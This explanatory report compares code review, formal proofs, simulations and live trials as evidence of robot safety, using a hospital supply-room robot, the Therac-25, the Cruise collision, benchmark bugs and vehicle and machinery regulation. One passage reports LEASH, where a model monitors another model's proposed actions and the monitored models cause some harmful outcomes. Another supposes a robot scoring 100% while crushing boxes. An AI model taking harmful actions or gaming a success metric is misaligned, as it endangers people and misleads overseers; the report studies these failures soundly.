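Li and colleagues report that the set-ups Claude Code wrote with the Sonnet 4.6 model ran without error in 9 of 10 runs on each of three tasks: moving a simulated four-legged robot, moving a humanoid, and lifting an object. None of those runs produced a policy that met the task's criteria. For example, if the reward depends on which way the robot faces but the policy never receives that direction as an input, the policy can't learn to steer even though all the code works.

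This is good evidence that code shouldn't be trusted just because it runs, but weaker evidence against review. Je-Gal and colleagues' own system, ARPG, writes the goal, variables, constraints and rewards in a fixed order. When the language model reports low confidence in a step, another agent checks that step against a list before the system writes any simulator code. ARPG produced successful policies in 9, 4 and 4 of ten runs on the same three tasks. It differs from Claude Code in other ways, so the checking may not explain all of the improvement. But the result suggests that reviewing a training design is worthwhile even when nobody can read the resulting policy.

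Reviewing training code could also reveal faults that trials miss, such as the scaling error in the Toyota team's training data, which the team's physical trials had not exposed.

### Mistakes in the specification

Some robots use a planner that reads a problem file listing the objects, their starting positions and the goal. *Planetarium* (2024) tests whether language models can turn a description in ordinary language into such a file. A file is *parseable* if the software can read it, *solvable* if some plan leads from the start to the goal, and *correct* if it means the same as a reference file.

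Li and colleagues report that 96.1% of the files GPT-4o produced without examples were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. About 70% of the files therefore described a problem that a planner could solve, but the wrong one. If a nurse asks for gloves and saline and the file mentions only gloves, a checker can prove that the plan reaches the written goal even though the nurse won't get the saline.

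In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), automatic review was little better than guessing. A language model checked similar planning files for errors of meaning and was right 55% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. Both results involve older models, and current ones may do considerably better.

People make such mistakes too. For another part of their study, Tu and colleagues used 117 programming tasks from earlier research, each with formal properties that a correct program should satisfy. Engineers checked the tasks and had to revise 53 of them, finding wrong constants, contradictions and properties that were true of any program. A wrong constant could make a correct program fail the formal check or let a faulty one pass.

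Li and colleagues note that checking an obvious safety property for a valve would have labelled some sabotaged factory programs as safe, even though those programs never finished running. This is probably because a program that hangs never opens the valve at the wrong moment.

Trials don't avoid the problem, because the rule for success is also a specification. If the hospital's rule were only that the right item must reach the tote, a robot that crushed every box could score 100%. Unlike a simulation, though, a live trial involves nurses who use the items, and they will complain about crushed boxes even if the rule doesn't cover damage.

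### From running the program to running the robot

None of these studies tested a physical robot on its real job. SemaPLC's controller software was not connected to a factory, the ABB and ARPG tests took place in simulators, and Planetarium compares files. The studies show that checks on a program's text miss many errors, but most of those errors could have been found without a live trial.

*PLCWorld* (2026) connects generated factory programs to a simulated plant. To check the controller side, it ran 1,205 programs on two implementations of the controller language, in 5,570 matched cases. Both gave the same results for task success and safety violations in every case. But both used the same simulated plant and scoring program, so the matching results do not show whether a real tank would fill at the simulated rate.

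The full records of the runs differed in 18 cases. In five of these, one implementation checked for numbers that were too large and the other let them wrap round to a different value. The source code was identical, so a reviewer who read only the program couldn't have known which would happen. The difference came from the controller's own software, which supports the premise that behaviour depends on things outside the code.

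Simulators can also create failures that would not happen on a real robot. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines tasks in which a robot places objects in thin-walled containers. In most failed attempts by two policies, the simulator had registered contact between objects that weren't touching. After the researchers changed a threshold in the simulator's collision detection, one policy's successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100 attempts, and the other's from 269 to 290 out of 300.

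The better evidence for physical trials before use comes from cases such as the endoscope controller that looked promising in replay but failed on hardware. These cases don't show that a physical trial can replace code review, because a fault may never appear during the trial.

### What a proof covers

However realistic the trials are, the main reason to keep code review is that a formal proof can cover every situation its model allows, while a trial can include only some of the situations the robot may face.

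Suppose the supply-room safety controller stores ten on/off values and reads ten on/off signals in each cycle. Over 20 cycles, the signals can arrive in 2²⁰⁰ different sequences, a number with 61 digits. Testers can try only a tiny share of them. But what the controller does next depends only on its stored values and the current signals, which have at most 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations.

A program called a *model checker* can cover every possible sequence of signals. It starts from the controller's state at power-up, works out every state that could follow in one cycle, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. If the rule "slow down when the sensor reports a person" holds in all these states, it holds however long the sequence is. If it fails in one, the model checker gives the sequence that leads to the failure. For example, the controller might remove the speed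 limit when an operator switches to remote control in the same cycle that a person walks in. A trial would find this only if both events happened in the same cycle.

Proofs can also show that a request is impossible, which a robot's failure in a trial cannot. Li and colleagues describe Lang2LTL, which translates navigation commands into logical formulas. It correctly interpreted 52 commands to a four-legged robot, 12 of them impossible, and the planner rejected those 12. A method that wrote an ordinary program for each command produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52. It did not explicitly identify the impossible commands, but it handled changes in wording better.

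The guarantee applies only to the model. The model checker works from the signal "person within a metre", which the sensor may not send when a nurse crouches behind a trolley. The proof also assumes that the brakes work as the model describes. Engineers have to test the physical robot to find out whether these assumptions are true.

Some formal verifiers can't check the properties that matter most. Tu and colleagues ran one on 1,293 programs written by SemaPLC. It reached a verdict on 87% of properties for programs with decimal numbers and 76% for those with neither decimals nor timers. For the 32 programs with timers, it reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties, mostly because it couldn't handle the constructs involved. A safety controller that must stop an arm within 0.1 seconds needs a timer. Other verification tools are designed for timing, but a vendor who says that code has passed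 formal verification should also list the properties that got no verdict.

### The Therac-25

The best-known evidence that use and system testing can miss deadly software faults comes from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

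In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays when the patient was due to receive electrons, then quickly corrected the mistake. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator changed the treatment and finished editing within that time, part of the software did not register the change. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set to a dangerous mixture of the two.

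After that accident, the manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. After a second overdose at the same hospital, its physicist and the operator worked out that fast typing caused the fault, and practised until they could trigger it at will. Testers who typed slowly would not have triggered it, no matter how many treatments they entered.

An accident in Yakima, Washington, involved a different fault. During set-up, the software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the position of part of the machine whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment with the part out of place, the machine could deliver an overdose.

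If the timing of the button press were random, each test with the part out of place would have had about a 1 in 256 chance of revealing the fault. Testers would have needed about 765 such tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A reviewer who asked what happens when the counter is full could have found it in an afternoon. The fault was corrected by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value instead of counting. As with Ariane 5, the fault occurred when a number became too large for its storage.

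Review and testing both have limits. The fault in Tyler involved several tasks running at once, which is hard to follow by reading the code, and a trial with fast, experienced operators might have revealed it. The manufacturer's safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that earlier testing had reduced them. Leveson and Turner concluded that testing the complete system isn't enough, and called for extensive testing and formal analysis of the software's separate parts. They also warned against blaming the accidents on a few bugs.

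The earlier Therac-20 had the same editing fault, but the fault did not cause overdoses because the machine had separate protective circuits. The Therac-25's designers had largely replaced those circuits with software.

### A controller small enough to review

The Therac-20 suggests a way to support a safety claim even though nobody can read a learned policy. If the safety controller enforces the speed limit, the claim depends on the controller's program, the sensors and the brakes, and no longer on the policy's weights. Engineers can read the program, or prove that it follows its rules, and test the sensors and brakes.

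Li and colleagues note that small, stable requirements such as boundaries and speed limits are easier to specify and enforce than the meaning of a new instruction. The safety controller can therefore keep the arm below 25 cm per second near a person, but it can't check whether the robot has taken the right drug from the shelf. It may also let the gripper slowly crush a glass vial if the force stays within the set limit.

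The safety controller loses much of this advantage if it is a learned model. Li and colleagues describe LEASH, in which one model reviews the task and the actions that another model proposes. Over 92 simulated tasks, it reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 11.23% to zero for GPT-6 Astra and from 61.23% to 12.68% for GPT-6 Luna. But nobody can read the reviewing model's weights to find out which harmful actions it will miss. With 92 tasks, a measured rate of zero is also consistent with a true rate of about 3%.

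### Faults in the tests

Review can also show that a test result is wrong. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined seven simulated benchmarks for robot manipulation and found 22 bugs and four design limitations. They first became suspicious because some methods that speed up a policy by approximating its calculations appeared to make it more successful, although an approximation shouldn't add any ability.

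In one group of tasks, the original policy succeeded in 0.4% of attempts. One of the bugs was that the benchmark took an instruction from an old file name, so the robot received an instruction to turn a stove on when the scoring program required it to be off. After the researchers' corrections, the policy's success rate on that group rose to 53.2%.

No number of further rollouts would have corrected that 0.4%.

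The corrections also moved the original policy from last place to first, but all four policies were practically equal both before and after. The three accelerated versions rose to between 52.2% and 52.8%. Other corrections made a real difference to the comparison. In a fan-placing task, the original policy was 21 percentage points behind one accelerated version before the simulated objects were given realistic weights, and 5 points ahead afterwards.

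Some of the other faults would be easy to find in the code or settings but hard to see in a table of scores:

- In one task, a bottle that the robot knocked off the table could roll into the area that counted as the bin. The scoring program recorded a success.
- A simulated hammer weighed 1 gram. When the team corrected this to a realistic weight, the original policy's success rate at hitting a block fell from 79% to 27%.
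- In some kitchen tasks, the starting counter and the destination could be the same counter, so the robot had succeeded before it moved.

Chen and colleagues found these faults by studying behaviour as well as reading code. They picked out tasks with odd scores and plotted the paths of the objects and the gripper against the area that counted as success. This showed them where to look in the code, and they often found the cause there.

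Other researchers have found similar problems. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) reports that some scoring programs accepted failures and others rejected successes. Repairing them changed the published success rates of existing policies. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues checked five benchmarks for weaknesses such as tasks that a policy can solve by a shortcut. Two of the five, LIBERO and CALVIN, failed several checks.

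The hospital's trial will depend on code too, even though the boxes and nurses are real. A program picks the version for each request, starts the two-minute clock and compares the barcode with the order. If the clock starts when the robot sets off instead of when the nurse presses the button, the robot can keep her waiting for five minutes and still pass. Someone should review these few hundred lines of code before the first fetch.

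### How industrial practice combines the two

ISO 10218-2:2025, the international standard for integrating industrial robots, combines practical tests and observation of the robot in operation with other verification methods, including review of the safety software. For a fenced robot, for example, testers can open the gate and confirm that the arm stops. That test doesn't show whether the arm would still stop after a wire broke or if someone opened the gate during start-up, so engineers also need to examine the design. A supply-room robot isn't an industrial robot, but the hospital could sensibly ask for both tests and review.

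Tu and colleagues added checks one at a time to measure how much each contributed, using one language model on the 65 plant tasks. With no checks, the average behaviour score was 23.1. It rose to 30.3 when the agent reviewed its program against the requirements, to 43.7 when it also compiled the program and repaired errors, and to 54.1 when it also ran the program. The gain from each check depends on the order. Running the program might have added more if it had come first, although a program has to compile before it can run.

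In SemaPLC, any edit also cancels every earlier pass, and the system compares the delivered file with the one it last compiled. The hospital could ask the vendor for the same guarantee, so that a result for an older version of the software doesn't count as evidence for the current one.

Written rules can also help people interpret a trial. SafeVLA-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey, expresses safety requirements as logical formulas and checks them against recordings of simulated runs. Policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still broke a rule in 18–28% of episodes. The same method could search the supply-room robot's logs for moments when the robot exceeded 25 cm per second near a person, but it would miss any that the sensors did not record.

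### Which evidence decides which claim

Trials and review are good at settling different claims, so "matters more" has no single answer.

| Claim about the supply-room robot | Evidence that can decide it | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| It completes at least 90% of requests | A live trial | Review of the scoring program |
| The safety controller orders a slowdown whenever the sensor reports a person | A proof or thorough review | Tests that the installed program matches the reviewed one |
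| The robot slows down before it reaches a person | Physical tests of detection and braking, together with review of the controller | Conditions such as crouching people and worn brakes |
| The latest update changed only the screen | A comparison of the two versions' code | A short trial, in case the comparison missed something |

Trials matter more than review for the success rate and for almost anything else that depends on the learned policy. Review can sometimes rule out success, for instance if the arm is too short to reach the top shelf, but it can't show that the robot will grip a sagging bag of saline nine times in ten.

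Code review can reveal more than a live trial about rare software faults. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the safety controller has a fault that harms someone on one fetch in 10,000. A clean trial of 300 fetches lowers that estimate only to 9.7%. If a review would find such a fault 70% of the time, a clean review lowers it to about 3.2%. The 70% is an assumption, which the vendor could test by planting known faults in a copy of the code and counting how many the reviewers find.

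Behaviour tests are more informative than code review when a fault comes from the room. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that glare from the window makes one fetch in 20 fail. If 300 fetches spread over sunny and cloudy days all succeed, the engineer can practically rule out that possibility. A code review would leave the estimate at 10%, because the code contains no information about the glare.

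When trials and review disagree, the result that shows a problem usually deserves more weight. If the robot touches a nurse despite a proof that it must stop, the proof rests on a false assumption or the robot is running different software. If a reviewer finds a counter that skips a safety check on every 256th cycle, 300 fetches without an incident don't justify leaving it in.

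## From supervised trial to ordinary use

Suppose the newer version of the supply-room policy completes 190 of 200 real fetches in a ten-day trial in October, without a harm event. The hospital now has good evidence that the robot succeeds in at least 90% of requests under the conditions of those ten days. It still has to decide how much of the work to give the robot, how quickly, and under what circumstances to take it back.

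### What the trial leaves open

A ten-day trial in October won't include low winter sun, a flu outbreak that empties half the shelves, or a supplier's change to the saline packaging. Engineers can stage the conditions they think of. According to University of York guidance on automated driving, simulation is much better at testing known triggers of failure than unknown ones, and some tests with the real vehicle will always be necessary. But unknown conditions arise in a real trial only as often as they naturally occur, so some will first appear in ordinary use.

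Wear can also go unnoticed. At 50 fetches a day, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time fails about 75 times in a 30-day month. If fetches were independent, chance would rarely push that above 100, so a higher count would be a reason to inspect the gripper. But fetches on the same day tend to fail together. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the hospital would need to see about 137 failures, a success rate of 91%, to be equally confident that something had changed. Measuring grip force and stopping distance every month would probably reveal wear sooner.

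The staff's behavior changes too. Nurses can hide wear on the robot by helping it, for example when they start putting the boxes it tends to drop at the front of the shelf. They also stop checking its work. Suppose the robot makes 50 fetches a day and brings the wrong item once in 200 fetches. If nurses notice 95% of these mistakes at first, they miss one about every 80 days. If a year later they notice only 50%, they miss one every eight days, even though the robot's error rate hasn't changed.

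### An update and the tests to repeat

Six weeks after the trial, the vendor sends an update. It adds a button to the request screen, retrains the policy on recordings of the new saline bags, and raises the robot's driving speed from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. The safety controller's program stays the same.

| Change | Earlier evidence that no longer counts | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New button | None, if a comparison of the code confirms that nothing else changed | A few requests by nurses |
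| Retrained policy | The success rate, and how close the arm comes to people | The 500 simulated fetches, the 60 staged layouts, and a supervised trial |
| Higher driving speed | Stopping distances, detection of people while driving, and impact forces | Sandboxed tests at the new speed with a full load, then supervised driving |

Even if the vendor only added some recordings, retraining can change weights throughout the network, so a policy that has learned the new bags may have become worse at picking up gloves. If the update made the robot fail on one layout in 20, a random set of 60 would include at least one of those layouts about 95% of the time. A test on 60 layouts would often miss a rarer fault, or one that appears only on some attempts.

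The new speed matters more for safety. With good brakes, the stopping distance rises from 11 cm to 24 cm, and the spring model of an impact gives a 60% higher peak force. The proof of the safety controller still holds if it covered the new speed limit. If the engineers fixed the speed limit at 0.5 in the model, they have to run the proof again.

The hospital should also test the three changes together. A robot that brakes from a higher speed may stop a few centimetres further along, so the policy would have to reach for every box from a slightly different place. Separate tests of the brakes and of the policy in the old parking position would not reveal this.

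Each retrained policy also needs its own record of clean fetches. If the vendor updated the policy every month, the hospital would be running trials almost constantly. The hospital might reasonably accept two larger updates a year instead and treat urgent repairs separately.

Regulators of road vehicles face the same burden. In Britain, UN rules on software updates became compulsory for new types of vehicle on 1 June 2026, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. A Dutch proposal of October 2026, listed on the document site GlobalAutoRegs, would have authorities regulate how a manufacturer develops, changes and monitors its AI models, so that they would not have to re-approve each updated model. This could work if the manufacturer reruns its tests after each update, but a hospital that accepts such an arrangement should ask to see the results.

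### Releasing the robot in stages

In a *staged release*, the robot gets more work or less supervision only after it meets a condition the hospital set in advance. The figures below are examples.

| Stage | Evidence needed to start it | Event that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: nurses fetch the items while the software records what it would have done | Sandboxed trials in which every limit held | The software misses a person in the room |
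| Supervised operation, with an observer at the stop button | The right item chosen in 300 silent requests, and nobody missed | Any contact with a person |
| Weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., with someone on call | At least 189 successes in 200 supervised fetches, and no harm events | Any contact with a person, or a monthly success rate below 91% |
| Nights and a second supply room | 3,000 fetches without harm, plus supervised fetches at night and in the second room | The same events, counted separately for each room and shift |

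Silent running is cheap and safe because the motors are off. This open-loop test can show whether the software finds the right shelf and detects the nurse, but not whether the arm can pick up the box.

A robot needs new trials before ordinary use because the room and the lighting change. Japan Airlines has introduced its driverless baggage and cargo tractors airport by airport. TravelWires' *JAL introduces driverless cargo towing at Fukuoka Airport* reports launches at Haneda and Narita in December 2025 and a third planned for 26 October 2026 at Fukuoka, on a route of about 1.7 km. To prepare for the Fukuoka launch, the airline and the airport operator wrote operating rules and altered the airport's infrastructure.

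The rule for withdrawing the robot from ordinary use should allow for chance failures. If the hospital withdraws it whenever it fails three times in a block of 20 fetches, a robot with a steady success rate of 95% would trigger the rule by chance about once every five days, and staff would soon ignore the rule. It is better to judge success over a month, but a single contact with a person should be enough to stop the robot.

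Near misses can give an earlier warning than injuries, but only if they predict injuries. A European Commission study, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested near-miss measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is encouraging, but someone would have to check separately whether the arm's distance from a nurse works as well.

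### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

Exponent, an engineering firm, investigated the technical causes. Its report came out in January 2024 alongside one by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and therefore moved the car out of traffic, which is sensible after a side impact but dangerous when someone is under the car. One of the side cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track them.

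Cruise estimated in its recall filing to the US road safety regulator that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A road trial of a million miles would have had a 90–99% chance of missing it. An engineer could have found the fault without driving millions of miles by listing every movement the car makes by itself after a collision, asking what would happen if a person were still touching it, and trying each case with a dummy. This is much easier to say in hindsight, but the supply-room vendor could still do the same for the robot's movement when it backs away after a bump.

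California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported that Cruise had planned to let regulators see the dragging in a video, but that poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly, and staff didn't point it out. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, among other things. A rule for withdrawing a robot after an accident is of little use if the people who apply it don't learn what happened, so the hospital should have direct access to the robot's logs.

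### The safety case

By this stage the hospital has proofs, simulations, sandboxed tests and trial results, and needs to know which claim each one supports. A *safety case* sets this out in writing. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. One part of the robot's safety case might read:

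- **Claim:** the robot does not hit anyone hard enough to injure them while it drives in the supply room.
- **Argument:** it detects people in time, brakes before reaching them, and hits them only gently if it fails to stop.
- **Evidence:** tests with a moving dummy, measured stopping distances, impact measurements, and the proof of the safety controller.
- **Assumptions:** a dry floor, brakes inspected every month, a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, and the software version from the October trial.

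When the update arrives, the engineers can see from their record of assumptions which two are no longer true and which evidence depended on them. Without the record, they would have to work this out from memory, and the person who ran the braking tests may have left.

The main danger is that people write the safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious hazards. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. The supply-room vendor might similarly treat a clean trial as a reason to skim the hazard list. Someone outside the project could help by looking for ways each claim in the safety case could be false.

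### How the UN approves driverless vehicles

The first global rules for driverless road vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, centre on a safety case. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from DGITM at the French transport ministry, describes the method behind the rules as a combination of audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

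The simulated, track and road tests complement one another, much as a robot's simulated, sandboxed and live trials do. Auditors check how the company finds and repairs faults, including ones that no test has yet revealed. Monitoring can catch faults that the tests and audits miss.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes some of the detailed requirements. Manufacturers must choose situations of three types: normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, and failures of the vehicle's own parts. They must also define how they measure coverage of the operating conditions and set a target. Assessors then decide whether the simulated, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in making the coverage requirement sound demanding. Its claim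 that miles driven are "not evidence" goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which include road tests in the evidence.

The rules contain few fixed pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on a general assurance of safety instead of explicit performance figures. This lets one set of rules cover very different vehicles, but it leaves so much to assessors' judgment that two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. According to UN News, an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Test driving before release can't show that a vehicle meets this standard for deaths, so approval has to rest partly on the design, the audit and later monitoring.

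Learned driving software is harder to assess. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements, because it is hard to tell how they reach decisions or what caused an accident. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA called the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

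Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, which points to late January 2027. The procedure for Regulation 185 doesn't fit UN News's expectation that the new rules would take effect about a month after the June vote.

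### Two humanoid trials

No comparable approval exists for general-purpose robots in workplaces, so buyers have to rely mainly on what companies report. In January 2026 the British robot maker Humanoid announced the results of a two-week trial at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. Its robot, which has arms and wheels, moved plastic totes from a stack to a conveyor. According to Humanoid (2026), it moved 60 totes an hour, worked autonomously for more than 30 minutes at a stretch, and had an "uptime" of over eight hours. More than 90% of its attempts to pick up and place a tote succeeded, both overall and when it worked autonomously.

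Siemens (2026) repeated most of these figures in April but left out the 30 minutes. Readers of that statement could easily conclude that the robot had worked alone for eight hours. Neither company defined uptime in its announcement. In *Humanoids loading crates and robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* (2026), Siemens called it daily operating time, which might include pauses and help from people.

At that pace, a success rate just above 90% would mean about 50 failed attempts in an eight-hour day. Half an hour without a failure would also be unlikely, since the chance of 30 successes in a row at 90% is only about 4%. The robot may have recovered from some failures without help, or its success rate may have been well above 90%. Outsiders can't tell, because the announcements don't give the number of attempts, interventions, emergency stops or contacts with people. The announcements are good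 evidence that the robot can do this task in a working factory, but they provide almost no evidence about how often it might hurt someone.

A two-week trial of one task is too little evidence for the claim by Humanoid's founder in April that the partners had "proven that humanoid robots are ready for real-world industrial deployment". In January, his company had called the trial a first step. Euronews (2026) noted that the companies gave no date for wider use.

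A much longer trial began at Tokyo's Haneda airport in May 2026. According to Japan Airlines' *Japan's First Demonstration Experiment for Utilizing Humanoid Robots at Airports Begins* (2026), the partners first study the work to find areas where humanoid robots can operate safely, then run repeated tests in conditions that imitate the airport. The version published by GMO AI & Robotics, which supplies the robots and programs their movements, gives 2028 as the planned end and lists baggage, cargo and cabin cleaning among the tasks.

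This is a sensible order, but the companies' announcement gives no target success rate, no limit on harm events and no condition for moving from one step to the next. Some coverage has also described the work as further along than the announcement did. Tech Times wrote in May that the robots were already handling cargo containers on the tarmac, although it also quoted the airline saying that feasibility studies and risk assessments were continuing.

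Responsibility at Haneda is also divided. AGC Communication News' *GIAPPONE. La nuova Economia Androide made in China* points out that the robot's maker, GMO and the airline share work that a single supplier does elsewhere, and that a change in the airport's workflow may require a new motion program. Someone then has to decide which tests to repeat, and the partners would benefit from agreeing on who that is before the first such change.

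### The law on trials and updates

The UN rules apply to road vehicles, so a hospital in the European Union has to look at other laws. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions before they go on sale. The national authority must first approve the company's test plan. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw, qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must report serious incidents. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Staff can easily do this when a robot chooses the wrong box, but not after a collision.

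Article 60 originally covered only listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and a robot that fetches gloves may well fall outside that list. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the article to AI in many regulated products, so the hospital's lawyers need to check the amended text. These testing provisions were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had moved the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

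The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more directly with the robot and its updates. A physical or software change that the manufacturer had not planned, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, can count as a *substantial modification*. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine. The hospital could take on those duties if its own technicians raised the robot's driving speed. The regulation also requires a record of the safety software versions installed, kept for five years after each installation. Safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning need an assessment by an outside body, which gives the vendor another reason to keep the safety controller simple.

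These general rules don't deal in detail with robots that can fall over. Cutting the power stops an ordinary arm, but it may make a two-legged robot topple onto the person the stop was meant to protect. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, a safety engineer warned that such a fall could crush someone, and some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization expects to publish a standard on loss of stability by mid-2028. The Haneda trial will be in its last planned year by then, so its partners will have to set their own limits for most of the trial.
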